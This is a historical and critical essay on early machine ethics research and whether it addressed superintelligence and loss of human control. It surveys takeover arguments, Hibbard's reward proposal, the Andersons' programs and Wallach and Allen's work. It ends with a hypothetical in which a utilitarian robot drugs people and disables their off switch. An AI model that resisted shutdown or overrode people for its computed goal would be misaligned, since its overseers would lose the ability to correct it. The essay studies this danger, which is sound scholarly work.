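Joy's main arguments do not depend on who is right about free will. Kaczynski said explicitly that he was not predicting that machines would wilfully seize power. In his scenario they need only make better decisions than people, and in Moravec's they need only use resources more efficiently. Bringsjord's demonstration has the same weakness as Samuel's reply to Wiener, because a machine without a will can still drop the Earth if its programmers made a mistake.

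In fearing what people might do with robots, Bringsjord agreed with half of what he was criticising. Joy also worried about individuals with destructive technologies, and Kaczynski's second scenario is about an elite that uses machines to rule or exterminate everyone else.

He also doubted that machines with minds like ours were coming. He wrote that Joy and Moravec assumed a person is ultimately software that could run in a different body, which he considered a very large assumption. He thought nobody had made any progress towards explaining consciousness in machine terms. He observed that the smartest machines of the day could not match a sharp toddler in conversation.

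From this he built a short argument against computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation:

1. If computationalism is true, a concerted worldwide effort to build a machine with the cognitive power of a human being will succeed after some number of years, counting from 1950.
2. Such an effort has not succeeded after that number of years.
3. So computationalism is false.

Bringsjord thought fifty years was long enough. He said this argument should make believers in machine intelligence pause, though his case against Joy did not depend on it. He had often asked them how many years of failure would shake their confidence, and none had given him a number.

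### What has happened to these premises

By 2026 the comparison with a toddler is out of date. AI systems hold long conversations with adults on almost any subject, write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Bringsjord could still say that these machines lack the full cognitive power of a human, but he could no longer cite their conversation as evidence. His choice of fifty years also looks arbitrary now, because AI research produced its most striking results after more than seventy.

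Progress has not settled his claims about consciousness or his claim that some human thinking is beyond any computer. According to a speaker's note on a page headed *Abstract Christioph Bartneck*, he claims to have deduced from the armchair that the human mind will forever be superior to machines. William Rapaport, his opponent in a planned debate book, disagrees. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some aspect of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument is generally accepted.

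Even a successful proof would protect people less than it seems to, because a machine that can't do some kind of human thinking might still be better than people at business, research and war. Such a machine would be capable enough for both Kaczynski's argument and Moravec's to apply.

None of this shows that Bringsjord's judgement was unreasonable in 2005. Joy himself had written that the machines he designed clearly lacked the ability to think. He had argued for intelligent robots by 2030 mostly from the growth of computing power, and a critic could fairly reply that nobody knew what software to run on the hardware. Joy's forecasts also have a mixed record. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen in that time. Bringsjord's reasoning was weak because it treated fifty years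 without success as evidence that success was impossible, when the same evidence fitted the view that the problem was hard and would take longer.

### Logic as the alternative to giving up

Three months after the symposium, Bringsjord (2006) prepared a talk titled *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* In the slides, he asked how people could know in advance that robots in hospitals, on battlefields and in police forces would behave ethically. He summed up Joy's answer as "We can't", and warned that if the robots behaved immorally, "we are killed, or worse".

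His own answer was to let a robot take an action only after proving that it was permissible. People would first choose an ethical code, then write it in deontic logic, a formal language for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and put this logic into a computer. The system would have to be able to express each proof in plain English.

The slides illustrate this with an imaginary intensive care unit in 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and another looks after a stable patient who badly needs an expensive painkiller. The first robot could end the life support, and the second could delay the drug. Bringsjord wrote out several candidate codes and showed that a code forbidding both actions leads to the best outcome. He thought people would have to help with the proofs because machines were "such dim reasoners". That premise is also outdated, since AI systems can now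 write long formal proofs.

Bringsjord insisted on proof because he didn't trust people to watch a robot behave well many times and infer that it always will. He warned that this approach "will get us killed". Parnas had made much the same point about missile defence software, but he concluded that nobody should rely on such a system, while Bringsjord concluded that logic could make one reliable.

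The published version is even more explicit about the danger. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello called themselves optimists who thought that formal logic could "preclude doomsday scenarios of malicious robots taking over the world". The article, which developed a symposium paper, appeared in 2006 in a special issue on machine ethics that the Andersons edited. So within a year of the field's first meeting, at least one research group in machine ethics had given preventing a robot takeover as a reason for its work.

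It is less clear that the group worked on takeover itself. The robots in the hospital example do not try to avoid the prover, and people can remove them if they malfunction. Bringsjord and colleagues were designing a safeguard for fairly simple robots and hoped it would also work for dangerous ones.

### A rejected paper on superintelligence

The organisers also declined a paper by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison on machines far more intelligent than people. Hibbard put the text online with a review and his replies.

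Hibbard (2005) began *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* with the idea that societies had slowly moved towards equal rights partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. He thought that machines much more intelligent than people would end this rough equality and could change every relation of power. A person can know about 200 others well, he wrote, but a machine might know everyone in the world and could use that knowledge to predict and manipulate politics and the economy. He also discussed the singularity, the hypothesised point at which rapidly self-improving machines leave human intelligence behind, and warned that any prediction beyond it, including his own, deserved scepticism.

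Hibbard argued that people can choose machines' goals, whereas they have to accept human nature as evolution made it. He thought of a mind as a set of learning processes shaped by rewards, so the important decision was what to reward. He proposed rewarding machines for the long-term life satisfaction of all human beings, giving the most weight to the least happy. He saw that such a machine might arrange the deaths of people it could not make happy, so he suggested that it continue to count anyone who died as maximally unhappy.

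Critics had told Hibbard online that a machine rewarded for expressions of human happiness might fill the world with smiling dolls. He thought this absurd because a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at telling people from dolls. His reply misses the point, because a machine could tell them apart and still make dolls if dolls earned it the reward. It would be doing what Wiener's bottle factory did, and greater intelligence would not change its aim.

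Hibbard's political proposal was more original. He wanted a broad public movement, like the consumer safety and environmental movements, to demand regulation of the values that engineers give to intelligent machines. He rejected Joy's proposed ban because he thought the technology would become easier to build in secret and that well-regulated superintelligent machines would be good at finding illegal ones. He conceded that the public might have no time to act if machine intelligence grew explosively soon after people first noticed it. But he hoped it would grow more slowly, because a machine would need long experience of the human world to understand it.

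Hibbard also described how ordinary people could lose their power without any machine rebelling. Intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Weizenbaum had not made this argument, but Kulveit and colleagues made a similar one about soldiers and workers twenty years later. Hibbard said less about extinction than Joy did, but he dealt directly with loss of control to superintelligent machines.

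The reviewer wrote that the paper contained too many false or questionable statements to be presented. The reviewer denied that intelligence is the ultimate source of power, doubted both the trend towards equality and the claim that people are roughly equal in intelligence, and objected that few ethicists would settle a moral question by a vote. The reviewer also asked why intelligent machines would value everyone's happiness, and thought that Hibbard came close to contradicting himself by making machines both participants in society and servants of human happiness.

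Hibbard answered each point, and some of his answers are good. For instance, he had said that people ought to design machines to care about everyone's happiness, not predicted that machines would. On other points the reviewer was right to want more argument, since microbes and earthquakes have considerable power over people without being intelligent. Hibbard's reply that human intelligence defeats microbes is only partly true.

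The reviewer never called superintelligence too speculative or outside the scope of machine ethics. That and the keynote count against the idea that the field refused to discuss the subject. The organisers also invited Hibbard to present a poster and a short abstract, as he acknowledges in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. However, the reviewer did not discuss the paper's central proposal, public regulation of machines' values. The reviewer's criticisms could have come from dislike of the subject or simply from thinking the paper careless.

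After reading the proceedings, Hibbard complained that the symposium had neglected the practical challenges that intelligent machines would pose for society, such as nearly complete unemployment. He wrote that he knew of at least one other rejected paper on such matters, by an unnamed "well-known writer on AI ethics". A second rejection would strengthen his complaint, but without the paper nobody can judge whether it deserved a place or whether it concerned superintelligence.

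Hibbard, the rejected author, is the source for this episode. His documents show that the organisers received a paper on superintelligence and what one reviewer disliked about it, but not how the organisers reached their decision or whether the accepted papers met a higher standard. He was also not always accurate about those papers. He wrote that every paper on implementing ethics relied on logic except one that used a neural network, but Rzepka and Araki relied on statistics from the web, and the computer scientist Bruce McLaren's programs compared new cases with old ones.

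### The Andersons' answer to Joy

In 2007 the Andersons explained to other AI researchers why machine ethics mattered, and they too brought up Joy. They wrote that society might not let anyone develop autonomous intelligent machines unless researchers could build in safeguards against unethical behaviour. They mentioned murderous robots and computers from plays and films, and Joy's view that the only remedy was to give up dangerous technologies. They believed machine ethics research might offer a workable, more realistic solution.

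They also considered a machine that starts out behaving ethically and later decides to behave unethically for its own advantage, which is a fairly clear description of a loss of control. They suspected that people who feared this were thinking of human failings. Evolution may have made people selfish because they had to compete to survive, as the philosopher Eric Dietrich had argued, but engineers could build machines without that selfishness.

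This is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will be greedy or cruel as people are, but it does not answer Wiener or Kaczynski, whose arguments did not depend on selfish machines. The Andersons conceded that their answer might not satisfy everyone. They added that society might be unable to stop the research even if it decided the work was too dangerous. People would then need to have ethical principles ready, because living with intelligent, autonomous machines would be even worse if the machines had no ethics.

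The Andersons and their co-organiser Chris Armen had built a much more modest system, MedEthEx, which advised health-care workers on what to do when a competent adult patient refused a treatment. The worker could accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties were to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The program represented how far each option satisfied or violated each duty with a whole number from −2 to +2.

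These duties can conflict, and the Andersons knew of no rule for deciding which should take priority, so they had the computer learn one from examples. This type of dilemma allowed only 18 cases in which one option was ethically better. They gave the program the correct answers to four of them, along with the same four reversed as examples of what not to prefer. The program started with the useless rule that every action is better than every other, and narrowed it until it fitted all the examples. The resulting rule was that a health-care worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. In the other 14 cases, the rule gave the answers that ethicists agreed on.

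A second program, EthEl, applied the same rule to reminding elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose would cause and how soon, and EthEl calculated when to remind the patient and when to report a refusal. EthEl carried out the action it selected, whereas MedEthEx left the decision to its user. The Andersons therefore counted EthEl as an explicit ethical agent by Moor's definition.

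A program had found a rule that, as far as the Andersons knew, no ethicist had ever written down. This was impressive, but a system with two options and three duties provides very little support for the claim that machine ethics is a more realistic response to Joy than relinquishment. The Andersons had chosen medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than elsewhere, and the people around EthEl could switch it off at any time. They presented the programs only as a proof of concept, and did not explain how to get from reminders about medicine to machines on which a whole civilisation depends. When they introduced the subject to a wider public in *Robot be good*, they still used robots that assist the elderly as their example.

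The symposium reached *argue* on the four-grade scale. Bringsjord gave reasons for thinking that Joy was wrong about human extinction in a keynote lecture, so the participants almost certainly noticed the subject. The symposium did not reach *research*, because a single reply to Joy is not sustained work on a problem. Bringsjord and colleagues later came closer when they built on a symposium paper with the aim of preventing a takeover, but they studied robots that people could still control.

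The Andersons' 2007 promise comes close to *taking responsibility*, since two of the field's founders had offered machine ethics as the solution to the dangers Joy described. A critic could reasonably have held them to it. But it was their own promise, not the field's, and it does not appear in a later summary of their programme. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives the programme's aims as finding out what autonomous AI systems need to behave ethically and showing that ethics is computable.

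## The view that machine ethics set superintelligence aside for good reasons

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made a more modest case for machine ethics than the Andersons had, and explained why they mostly set superintelligence aside. Wallach had founded two computer consulting companies before he came to Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Allen was a philosopher at Indiana University, best known for his work on animal minds. The view that machine ethicists had good reasons for not studying takeover rests largely on Wallach and Allen, because they explained their reasons more fully than Moor or the Andersons did.

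### Incremental steps

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) starts with driverless trains, which were already running in Paris and Copenhagen. Suppose a train is out of control and its computer has to steer it towards either five railway workers or a child. The trains of the day could not take into account who would be hit. Allen, Wallach and Smit wanted philosophers and engineers to build machines that could.

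They dismissed takeover on the first page, writing that advanced robots will not "enslave or exterminate us, in the best traditions of science fiction". Their only support was that people have always adapted to their technology and that the benefits of autonomous machines will most likely outweigh the costs. Neither point does much to rule out extinction. Earlier technologies did not try to stop people from adapting to them, and a technology can be beneficial on balance in most possible futures and still carry a small chance of killing everyone.

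Later in the article they were less certain and more convincing. "We're not futurists", they wrote, and they did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were "real or illusory". They disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. So they proposed to work on incremental steps from existing technology, which might or might not eventually lead to "full-blown AI". This plan is attractive because it needs no forecast. Driverless trains and household robots will need some ethical competence whatever happens later. But since they did not know whether the barriers were real, they were not justified in denying, on the first page, that robots would ever exterminate us.

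Allen and colleagues did want to solve a problem close to Weizenbaum's. Hundreds of engineers at different companies work on the parts of a modern machine, and perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Weizenbaum had concluded that people should keep some decisions away from computers. Allen and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that if designers cannot predict what a machine will do, the machine has to be able to evaluate its own options. They expected this ability to let companies use autonomous machines in places that would otherwise be too risky.

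They did allow that people might prove unable to develop or manage artificial moral agents. In that case, they wrote, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more. In their own example of a bad decision by a machine, a person intervened. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using his credit card, and when he tried to buy petrol near the coast, the company's computer rejected the card as suspicious. He phoned the company and explained, and an employee removed the block. The employee could do this because she or he had the authority to overrule the computer, an authority people lose when they become too dependent on a system.

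### The last chapter of *Moral Machines*

Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* came out in November 2008 with a 2009 date. According to the publisher's summary, which they posted on their blog (Wallach and Allen 2008), the book argues that existing systems have at best an "operational morality", in which programmers and users make all the ethical decisions. It says machines need to move to a "functional morality", in which the machine itself has some basic sensitivity to ethical considerations, even if full moral agency is a long way off. These two categories do not match Moor's exactly. An autopilot already has a little functional morality in Wallach and Allen's scheme, but it would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's.

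Most of the book is about how to build such machines. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, a 2009 article for a philosophy magazine, Wallach describes two basic approaches. In a top-down approach, engineers start from an ethical theory or a set of rules and work out what a computer would need to follow it. A utilitarian computer, for example, would need a great deal of information about the world, human psychology and the effects of its actions to calculate which action did the most good. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns without written rules, by trying various actions and receiving rewards for good ones. Children learn in a somewhat similar way, although the learning programs of the time were far behind young children.

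Neither approach seemed likely to succeed alone, so Wallach and Allen recommended a hybrid. Tony Beavers wrote in his 2009 review of *Moral Machines* that they took virtue ethics as a good model for it. A virtue such as honesty combines the two approaches because it is partly a habit that people acquire through practice and partly something they can reason about.

The twelfth and last chapter covers dangers, rights and responsibilities. Wallach (2010) read from it in a talk to an organisation interested in the legal status of future beings. The chapter opens with imaginary headlines about robots marching on Washington for their civil rights, a robot army charged with genocide and the United Nations debating a ban on self-replicating AI. It then mentions the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec, who expected computers to reach human-level intelligence between about 2020 and 2050, and policy planners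 who were considering whether to regulate technologies that might threaten human existence.

The authors then explained why they had spent the previous eleven chapters on something else. They wrote that articles on building moral decision making into machines were "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the "flood of writing addressing speculative future scenarios".

The first of the chapter's three parts is about the singularity and how to ensure that AI with human or greater intelligence will be friendly to people. The second is about liability and rights, and the third is about public policy. So the authors did consider superintelligence, though they gave it roughly a third of one chapter in the book.

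Wallach, a leading machine ethicist, had a good opportunity to hear the case for worrying about superintelligence a year before his book appeared. He was due to speak at the 2007 Singularity Summit on "The Road to Singularity", according to IEET's *Wendell Wallach on the Singulairty*. The Singularity Institute convened the meeting, and about 600 people came, as Bailey (2007) reports in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Yudkowsky explained the intelligence explosion to them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, which could make it a dangerous competitor to people. This was one of the main arguments for expecting an AI takeover.

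### Which question was neglected

Wallach and Allen thought the practical question was being neglected, but the newcomers claimed that the control problem was. As late as 2014, Bostrom estimated that about six people were working on it full time.

Both sides could be right, because they were counting different things. The flood of writing that Wallach and Allen described included Kurzweil's hopes of uploading minds into computers and legal scholars' debates about whether a conscious machine is a person. Very little of it can have been research on how to keep a superintelligent machine under control. They compared technical articles on one subject with all the writing on another, and almost any technical literature looks small by that comparison. Few researchers worked on either subject in 2009. The shortage in machine ethics may also have been easing, since Yampolskiy and Fox described the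 previous decade's work on ethics for autonomous machines, including Friendly AI, as a "boom".

The shortage of writing on ethical machines was real, however, and long-standing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes a 1982 remark by Good that little had been written about ethical machines because "the urgent drives out the important". This confirms Wallach and Allen's observation, but Good thought people neglected the subject because it seemed remote, whereas Wallach and Allen thought people preferred subjects that were even more remote.

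Practical work also remained scarce long after the book came out. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, a conversation more than a decade later, Wallach said that nobody had made a serious effort to build a machine capable of moral judgement until a recent program called Delphi. Delphi was trained on people's judgements of everyday situations, and users soon found that it labelled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong but could label genocide as acceptable if it saved enough people. Allen was not impressed with Delphi and complained that its makers had rejected the top-down approach and never considered a hybrid.

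A lack of research on a question does not by itself justify studying it, since many questions attract little work because they do not matter. Wallach and Allen also needed to show that the practical question was important or that people could make progress on it, and they had a strong case that people could make progress. In 2009 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so a theory of how to control one might have applied to a design that nobody would ever build. A researcher who gave a hospital robot some ethical rules could test them and find their flaws. This work would help with superintelligence only if its lessons carried over to much more capable machines, which is far from certain, but it would be useful in hospitals either way.

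Allen put the argument most carefully in *The Future of Moral Machines*, a 2011 essay for The New York Times and the National Humanities Center. He wrote that he was sceptical about the singularity and that friendly AI would require considerable scientific progress. In the online discussion of the essay, he said he was trying to concentrate on the next five to ten years. He described a meeting of applied ethicists who regretted having paid no attention to the implantation of multiple embryos until a mother gave birth to octuplets. They had been too busy with human cloning, which was still science fiction. He thought discussions of robot rights could distract people in the same way. But he added that people collectively should think about both near and distant problems, and that he only wanted to "redress the balance".

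The most defensible version of the view that machine ethics had good reasons to set superintelligence aside is a proposal for dividing up the work. It does not require anyone to believe that superintelligence is impossible or safe. A field of a few dozen people cannot study everything, and someone had to work on the machines that companies were about to sell. The proposal gives outsiders no reason to avoid studying superintelligence and, if anything, assumes that somebody else is doing so.

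Allen's window of five to ten years is harder to defend as a limit on what deserves attention. If people need thirty years to learn how to control a very capable machine, they have to start long before it is ten years away. It was also hard to predict which capabilities would arrive within that window. Allen said in the same discussion that the best programs for the board game Go had reached only an advanced amateur level, and he called it an open question whether available methods could match the subtle judgement of the best human players. Five years later the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an interviewer asked Wallach whether the victory crossed a threshold that concerned him as an ethicist, and he said it did not. That was a reasonable answer,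 since winning at Go harms nobody, but the match showed that machines could acquire a kind of judgement sooner than many experts had expected.

The argument for starting with modest machines therefore depends heavily on a forecast about AI, though Wallach and Allen had hoped to do without one. Philosophers and ethicists had no special knowledge of how fast AI would advance, as Wallach and Allen acknowledged when they said they were not futurists.

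### The disaster they expected

Wallach and Allen did predict a catastrophe, but of a different kind. Beavers quotes their forecast that within a few years a computer system's decision "independent of human oversight" would cause "a catastrophic incident". On their blog, they wrote that it was "just a matter of time" before a computer or robot made a decision that caused a human disaster, probably in circumstances its designers could not have predicted.

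They opened the book with an example, which Yale Scientific's *Moral Machines* summarises. One day in 2012, blackouts spread along the East Coast of the United States. Security software interprets them as a possible terrorist attack and raises the alert to its highest level, which closes airports and forces planes to land. In the confusion two planes collide, killing everyone on board. The computers have followed their rules correctly and do not know what they are doing.

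The disaster that Wallach and Allen predicted in their blog post was a large accident, the kind of catastrophe that worried Borning and Parnas in the 1980s. Wallach and Allen distinguished it from a takeover by machines. In the same post, they wrote that engineers were far from being able to build robots that threatened human existence, and that nobody could know whether such robots were possible.

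The same post rates six ways of preventing harm:

| Strategy | Their estimate of its chances |
|---|---|
| Never let a machine face a decision whose consequences nobody can predict | Extremely low |
| Keep dangerous weapons away from computers | Too late |
| Give machines rules, such as Asimov's laws | Moderate |
| Give machines one overriding principle, such as the Golden Rule | Moderate |
| Educate a machine as one would a child | Promising, but in need of breakthroughs |
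| Give machines empathy, emotions and social understanding | Helpful in support of the previous three |

They thought the first strategy was hopeless because it would require people to stop developing computers and robots immediately. On weapons, they pointed to a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen. The remaining strategies would all make the machine behave better. Apart from the duty of obedience in Asimov's laws, nothing on the list concerns how people could stop or correct a machine that behaved badly anyway. That omission matters more for a system that a whole country depends on than for a cannon, which soldiers can disable.

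How accurate the forecast was depends on what counts as catastrophic, and Wallach and Allen did not say how many deaths or how much damage they had in mind. The flash crash of May 2010 came within two years of the book. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe* reports that about $1 trillion in market value vanished for a few minutes. The main American share index fell by more than 1,000 points and regained about 600 of them within twenty minutes. Automated trading contributed to the crash, but the market recovered most of the loss and nobody died. In August 2012, a trading program flooded the market with millions of mistaken orders, and Wallach and Allen (2012) linked to a news report of the incident on their blog that month.

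In March 2018, in a widely reported case, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018) reports that the car had been driving itself for nineteen minutes without input from the backup driver. This was one death, almost ten years after the book, and somebody was in the car to supervise it. Wallach and Allen correctly predicted how accidents would happen but, so far as these cases show, expected one as bad as their opening example too soon. Even that example would barely qualify as a catastrophe for a whole society, since the country would presumably have recovered within weeks.

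They came closer to discussing loss of control when they explained why machines would gain more autonomy. They thought commercial and military pressures would make the trend hard to stop. In the discussion of Allen's essay, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggested that people could simply decline to give machines so much autonomy that nobody could control or evaluate their actions. Allen doubted that people would insist on human supervision, because they did not insist on it for existing systems, whose morality was rudimentary at best. He also thought the market might drive out supervised systems because they cost more.

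This is a sound account of how people could gradually become dependent on machines, and competition plays the same part in recent work on passive loss of control. Allen, however, treated the decline of supervision as a fact about the market, and so as a reason to give machines some moral competence. He did not ask whether the decline might become irreversible.

### McCluskey's criticism and the authors' reply

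Peter McCluskey, who had followed the debate about Friendly AI, reviewed *Moral Machines* on his website in 2009. He described the book as a mostly accurate survey of what other people thought, but "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI".

McCluskey gave one example that goes beyond timing. Wallach and Allen mention an argument that an AI would value human beings because their diverse ideas would help it search through possible ideas. McCluskey asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with people's minds to make their ideas more diverse. This is the problem Wiener raised about machines that pursue goals literally. McCluskey thought Wallach and Allen missed it because they were picturing a mind like a human one.

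He also found them confused about the advocates of Friendly AI. They had wondered whether these advocates were trying to calm people's fears about AI, but he had seen them consistently try to make AI researchers more afraid. Their suspicion is odd because Allen, Wallach and Smit had themselves written in 2006 that the public needed reassurance that engineers had anticipated the dangers. Allen made a similar mistake in 2011, when he wrote that the optimists among believers in the singularity expected superintelligent machines to be "essentially friendly". Some did, but Yudkowsky pursued his project because he thought friendliness would be very hard to achieve.

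Another passage in the last chapter supports McCluskey's charge. Wallach read out a question about a robot that begs "in a plaintive voice" not to be turned off. The authors asked how people would decide whether to honour the plea. They considered whether the robot might deserve rights, but not whether a machine might plead to keep people from stopping it.

But "complacent" is not entirely fair to Wallach. In his 2009 magazine article, he asked whether society could ensure that advanced AI would be friendly and, if not, whether it should ban the research. He noted that future machines "might want to override restraints", and concluded that engineers should build morality into the foundations of complex systems rather than add it afterwards. Yudkowsky would have agreed with much of this argument about takeover, but it is only one sentence long. A few lines later, Wallach interpreted the fear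 that superior robots would threaten humanity as a sign of a wider distrust of science and technology, which does not show whether the fear is justified.

Allen and Wallach answered their critics in a 2012 chapter, acknowledging the complaint that their book had not given work on Friendly AI its due. They explained that two groups concerned with robot safety had formed because people had different expectations of the next twenty to fifty years. Machine ethicists shared the conservative expectations of most computer scientists, while the group around the Singularity Institute expected human-like and superhuman systems fairly soon. Allen and Wallach agreed that Yudkowsky's work on goals that stay stable as a machine changes would have obvious value for artificial moral agents if it succeeded. But they said nobody knew whether it would succeed, or which other technical problems people would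 have to solve before they could use it. They said that projects since the book had made collaboration between the two groups more likely, and they encouraged it.

The reply was friendly and conceded a good deal, but it answered only half of the criticism. Allen and Wallach again explained why they thought work on superintelligence was premature. They did not explain why a machine that valued human diversity would leave people's minds alone, or otherwise discuss what a superintelligence would do. Later events also weakened their comparison with machine learning. They said that discussing how to use sophisticated learning methods for moral decisions would be speculative until someone had developed such methods. Researchers developed them within a few years, and people who had already thought about the problem then had an advantage.

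*Moral Machines* reaches *argue* on the four-grade scale because it gives a reason for putting superintelligence second, one that McCluskey could dispute. It does not contribute to *research* on takeover, because it only briefly surveys other people's views on the subject. Allen later wrote a commentary on a chapter by Yudkowsky, so at least one machine ethicist engaged with the other group's work in print.

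It is less clear whether Wallach and Allen took responsibility for the question, because they changed their account of what the field covered. They briefly included the question in the field without assigning anyone to work on it. Wallach called the book the first to map a field with many names, including machine ethics, artificial ethics and friendly AI. He gave a similar list in a 2009 editorial, *The Conscience Of The Machine*. If Friendly AI was another name for machine ethics, controlling a superintelligence was part of the field's job. But the same editorial restricts the field's work "for the foreseeable future" mainly to making autonomous systems safe and keeping their actions in line with human values. By 2012 Friendly AI had become the work of a separate community.

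### Wallach's later view

Wallach's next book, *A Dangerous Master*, appeared in June 2015, five months after the San Juan conference. At its launch at the Carnegie Council, an ethics centre in New York, Wallach (2015) made a new and broader prediction that new technologies would lead to a dramatic increase in social disruption, economic and public health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies over the next twenty years. The prediction covered synthetic biology and geoengineering as well as AI, and he hoped that people would act on it and prove him wrong.

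He had not changed his mind about superintelligence. He called himself a "friendly skeptic" and doubted that people knew enough about intelligence to build a machine equal to a human, let alone one far superior. When he discussed weapons that choose their own targets, he mentioned the nightmare of machines that want to eliminate everyone, but said he did not know whether such science fiction was helpful.

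His remedy had changed more. In 2008 he and Allen had put most of their hopes in better-behaved machines, but in 2015 he suggested building moral machines along with many other measures, most of which concerned people and institutions. He wanted engineers to decide, before building a system, who would be responsible if it failed, and he wanted a moral principle that machines must not make decisions that kill people. With the law professor Gary Marchant, he proposed committees that would monitor a technology, identify gaps in its oversight and coordinate the people who could fill them, preferably through professional codes and industry standards rather than laws.

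He also wanted people to stay in charge of the machines they used. He liked the arrangement in aircraft, where automatic systems do most of the flying but a trained pilot can make the final decision. He asked his audience to put aside the argument that wise robots will decide better than "dumb humans". Moor had made a version of that argument in 1979, using the example of computers that drive cars.

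Wallach now worried about a gradual loss of control on a large scale. He said that technology was becoming the main influence on humanity's future. He referred to a dilemma that David Collingridge had described in 1980. People can most easily control a technology early on, before they know what harm it will do, and by the time they find out, it is too embedded in society to change. Weizenbaum had described the second half as an irreversible commitment. Wallach thought the dilemma too simple, because every technology passes through moments when a small intervention can change its course.

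This reasoning weakens the earlier case for leaving superintelligence until later. If the best times to intervene come early, researchers who wait until a danger is five to ten years away may miss them. Wallach did not apply the point to superintelligence, although he noted that recent breakthroughs in machine learning had alarmed AI researchers and made moral machines "a topic of great interest".

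The book came out after the 2015 cut-off, but he must have written most of it before then, so it is reasonable evidence that his interest in controlling technology predates the newcomers' success. His specific proposals for AI grew more ambitious the following year. According to *Tomorrow's smart machines* (2016), he recommended an oversight committee for AI and robotics, and wanted 10% of research funding in those fields to go to studying and adapting to the effects of intelligent machines on society. Santa Clara University's *How to Control AI* reports that he later argued for international governance because the threats from new technologies were global and potentially catastrophic.

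## Whether the methods of machine ethics could have dealt with loss of control

Machine ethicists wrote very little about superintelligence, but that would matter less if their methods could keep a very capable machine under human control. The Andersons had promised a more realistic answer to Joy than giving up the technology, and they described their methods in enough detail to work out what a much more powerful machine would do with them.

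### Adding up pleasure

Their first program followed hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure, counting everyone it affects equally. Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, called this "moral arithmetic", which made it an obvious theory to give to a computer. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how the program, JEREMY, worked. The user described each possible action and named the people it would affect. For each person, the user estimated how pleasant the result would be, which the program turned into a whole number from −2 to +2, and how likely it was, which became 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total. The Andersons' fuller version of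 the rule also includes duration, which they suggested measuring in days:

Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose a household robot has to decide what to do about a dirty floor. Ben is expecting guests and wants it clean, and Ana is asleep after a night shift. With some invented estimates, the rule gives these totals:

| Action | Ben | Ana | Total |
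|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Sweep quietly now | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.15 |
| Vacuum at noon, when Ana is up | 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The robot waits until noon, as a considerate person might.

Suppose a machine that can do far more, including obtaining and administering drugs, follows the same rule. It could put Ana and Ben on a drug that has a 50% chance of causing constant bliss for the 40 years, or 14,600 days, they have left to live, and a 50% chance of causing a year of the worst misery on the scale. For each of them, the bliss contributes 2 × 14,600 × 0.5 = 14,600 and the misery contributes −2 × 365 × 0.5 = −365. The total for both is 28,470, compared with 0.2 for vacuuming at noon.

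Ana and Ben might find out and try to switch the machine off. Disabling the switch might cause them both the greatest possible distress for a day, a loss of 4 points, while letting them use it would lose 28,470. The rule therefore requires the machine to stop them, even though the machine has no wish to survive and gives its own pleasure no weight. Building machines without human selfishness, as the Andersons hoped to do, would not help here.

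Nobody intended this result, but the arithmetic is correct. The rule limits intensity to 2 but sets no limit on duration or the number of people. Those two quantities vary little among a few everyday actions. Among millions of possible actions, though, some will have effects that last for decades or reach huge numbers of people, and one of those will probably score highest. Suppose the machine could create digital minds and the rule counted them as people. A million of them with the same 50% chance of 40 years of bliss would add 14.6 billion points, and Ana and Ben would hardly affect the total.

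JEREMY never ran into this problem because a person typed in the options, and nobody would have typed in the drug. Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version would have an advantage over people because its programmers could make it "consider all possible actions". That change makes the rule dangerous, because the program would then consider the drug too.

They soon gave up the rule because of a related problem, that it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They replaced it with the several duties of MedEthEx, which handles the drug case better. Its rating for each duty already takes account of duration and the number of people, so forty years of bliss can count for at most 2 points, which the machine has to weigh against a serious violation of autonomy.

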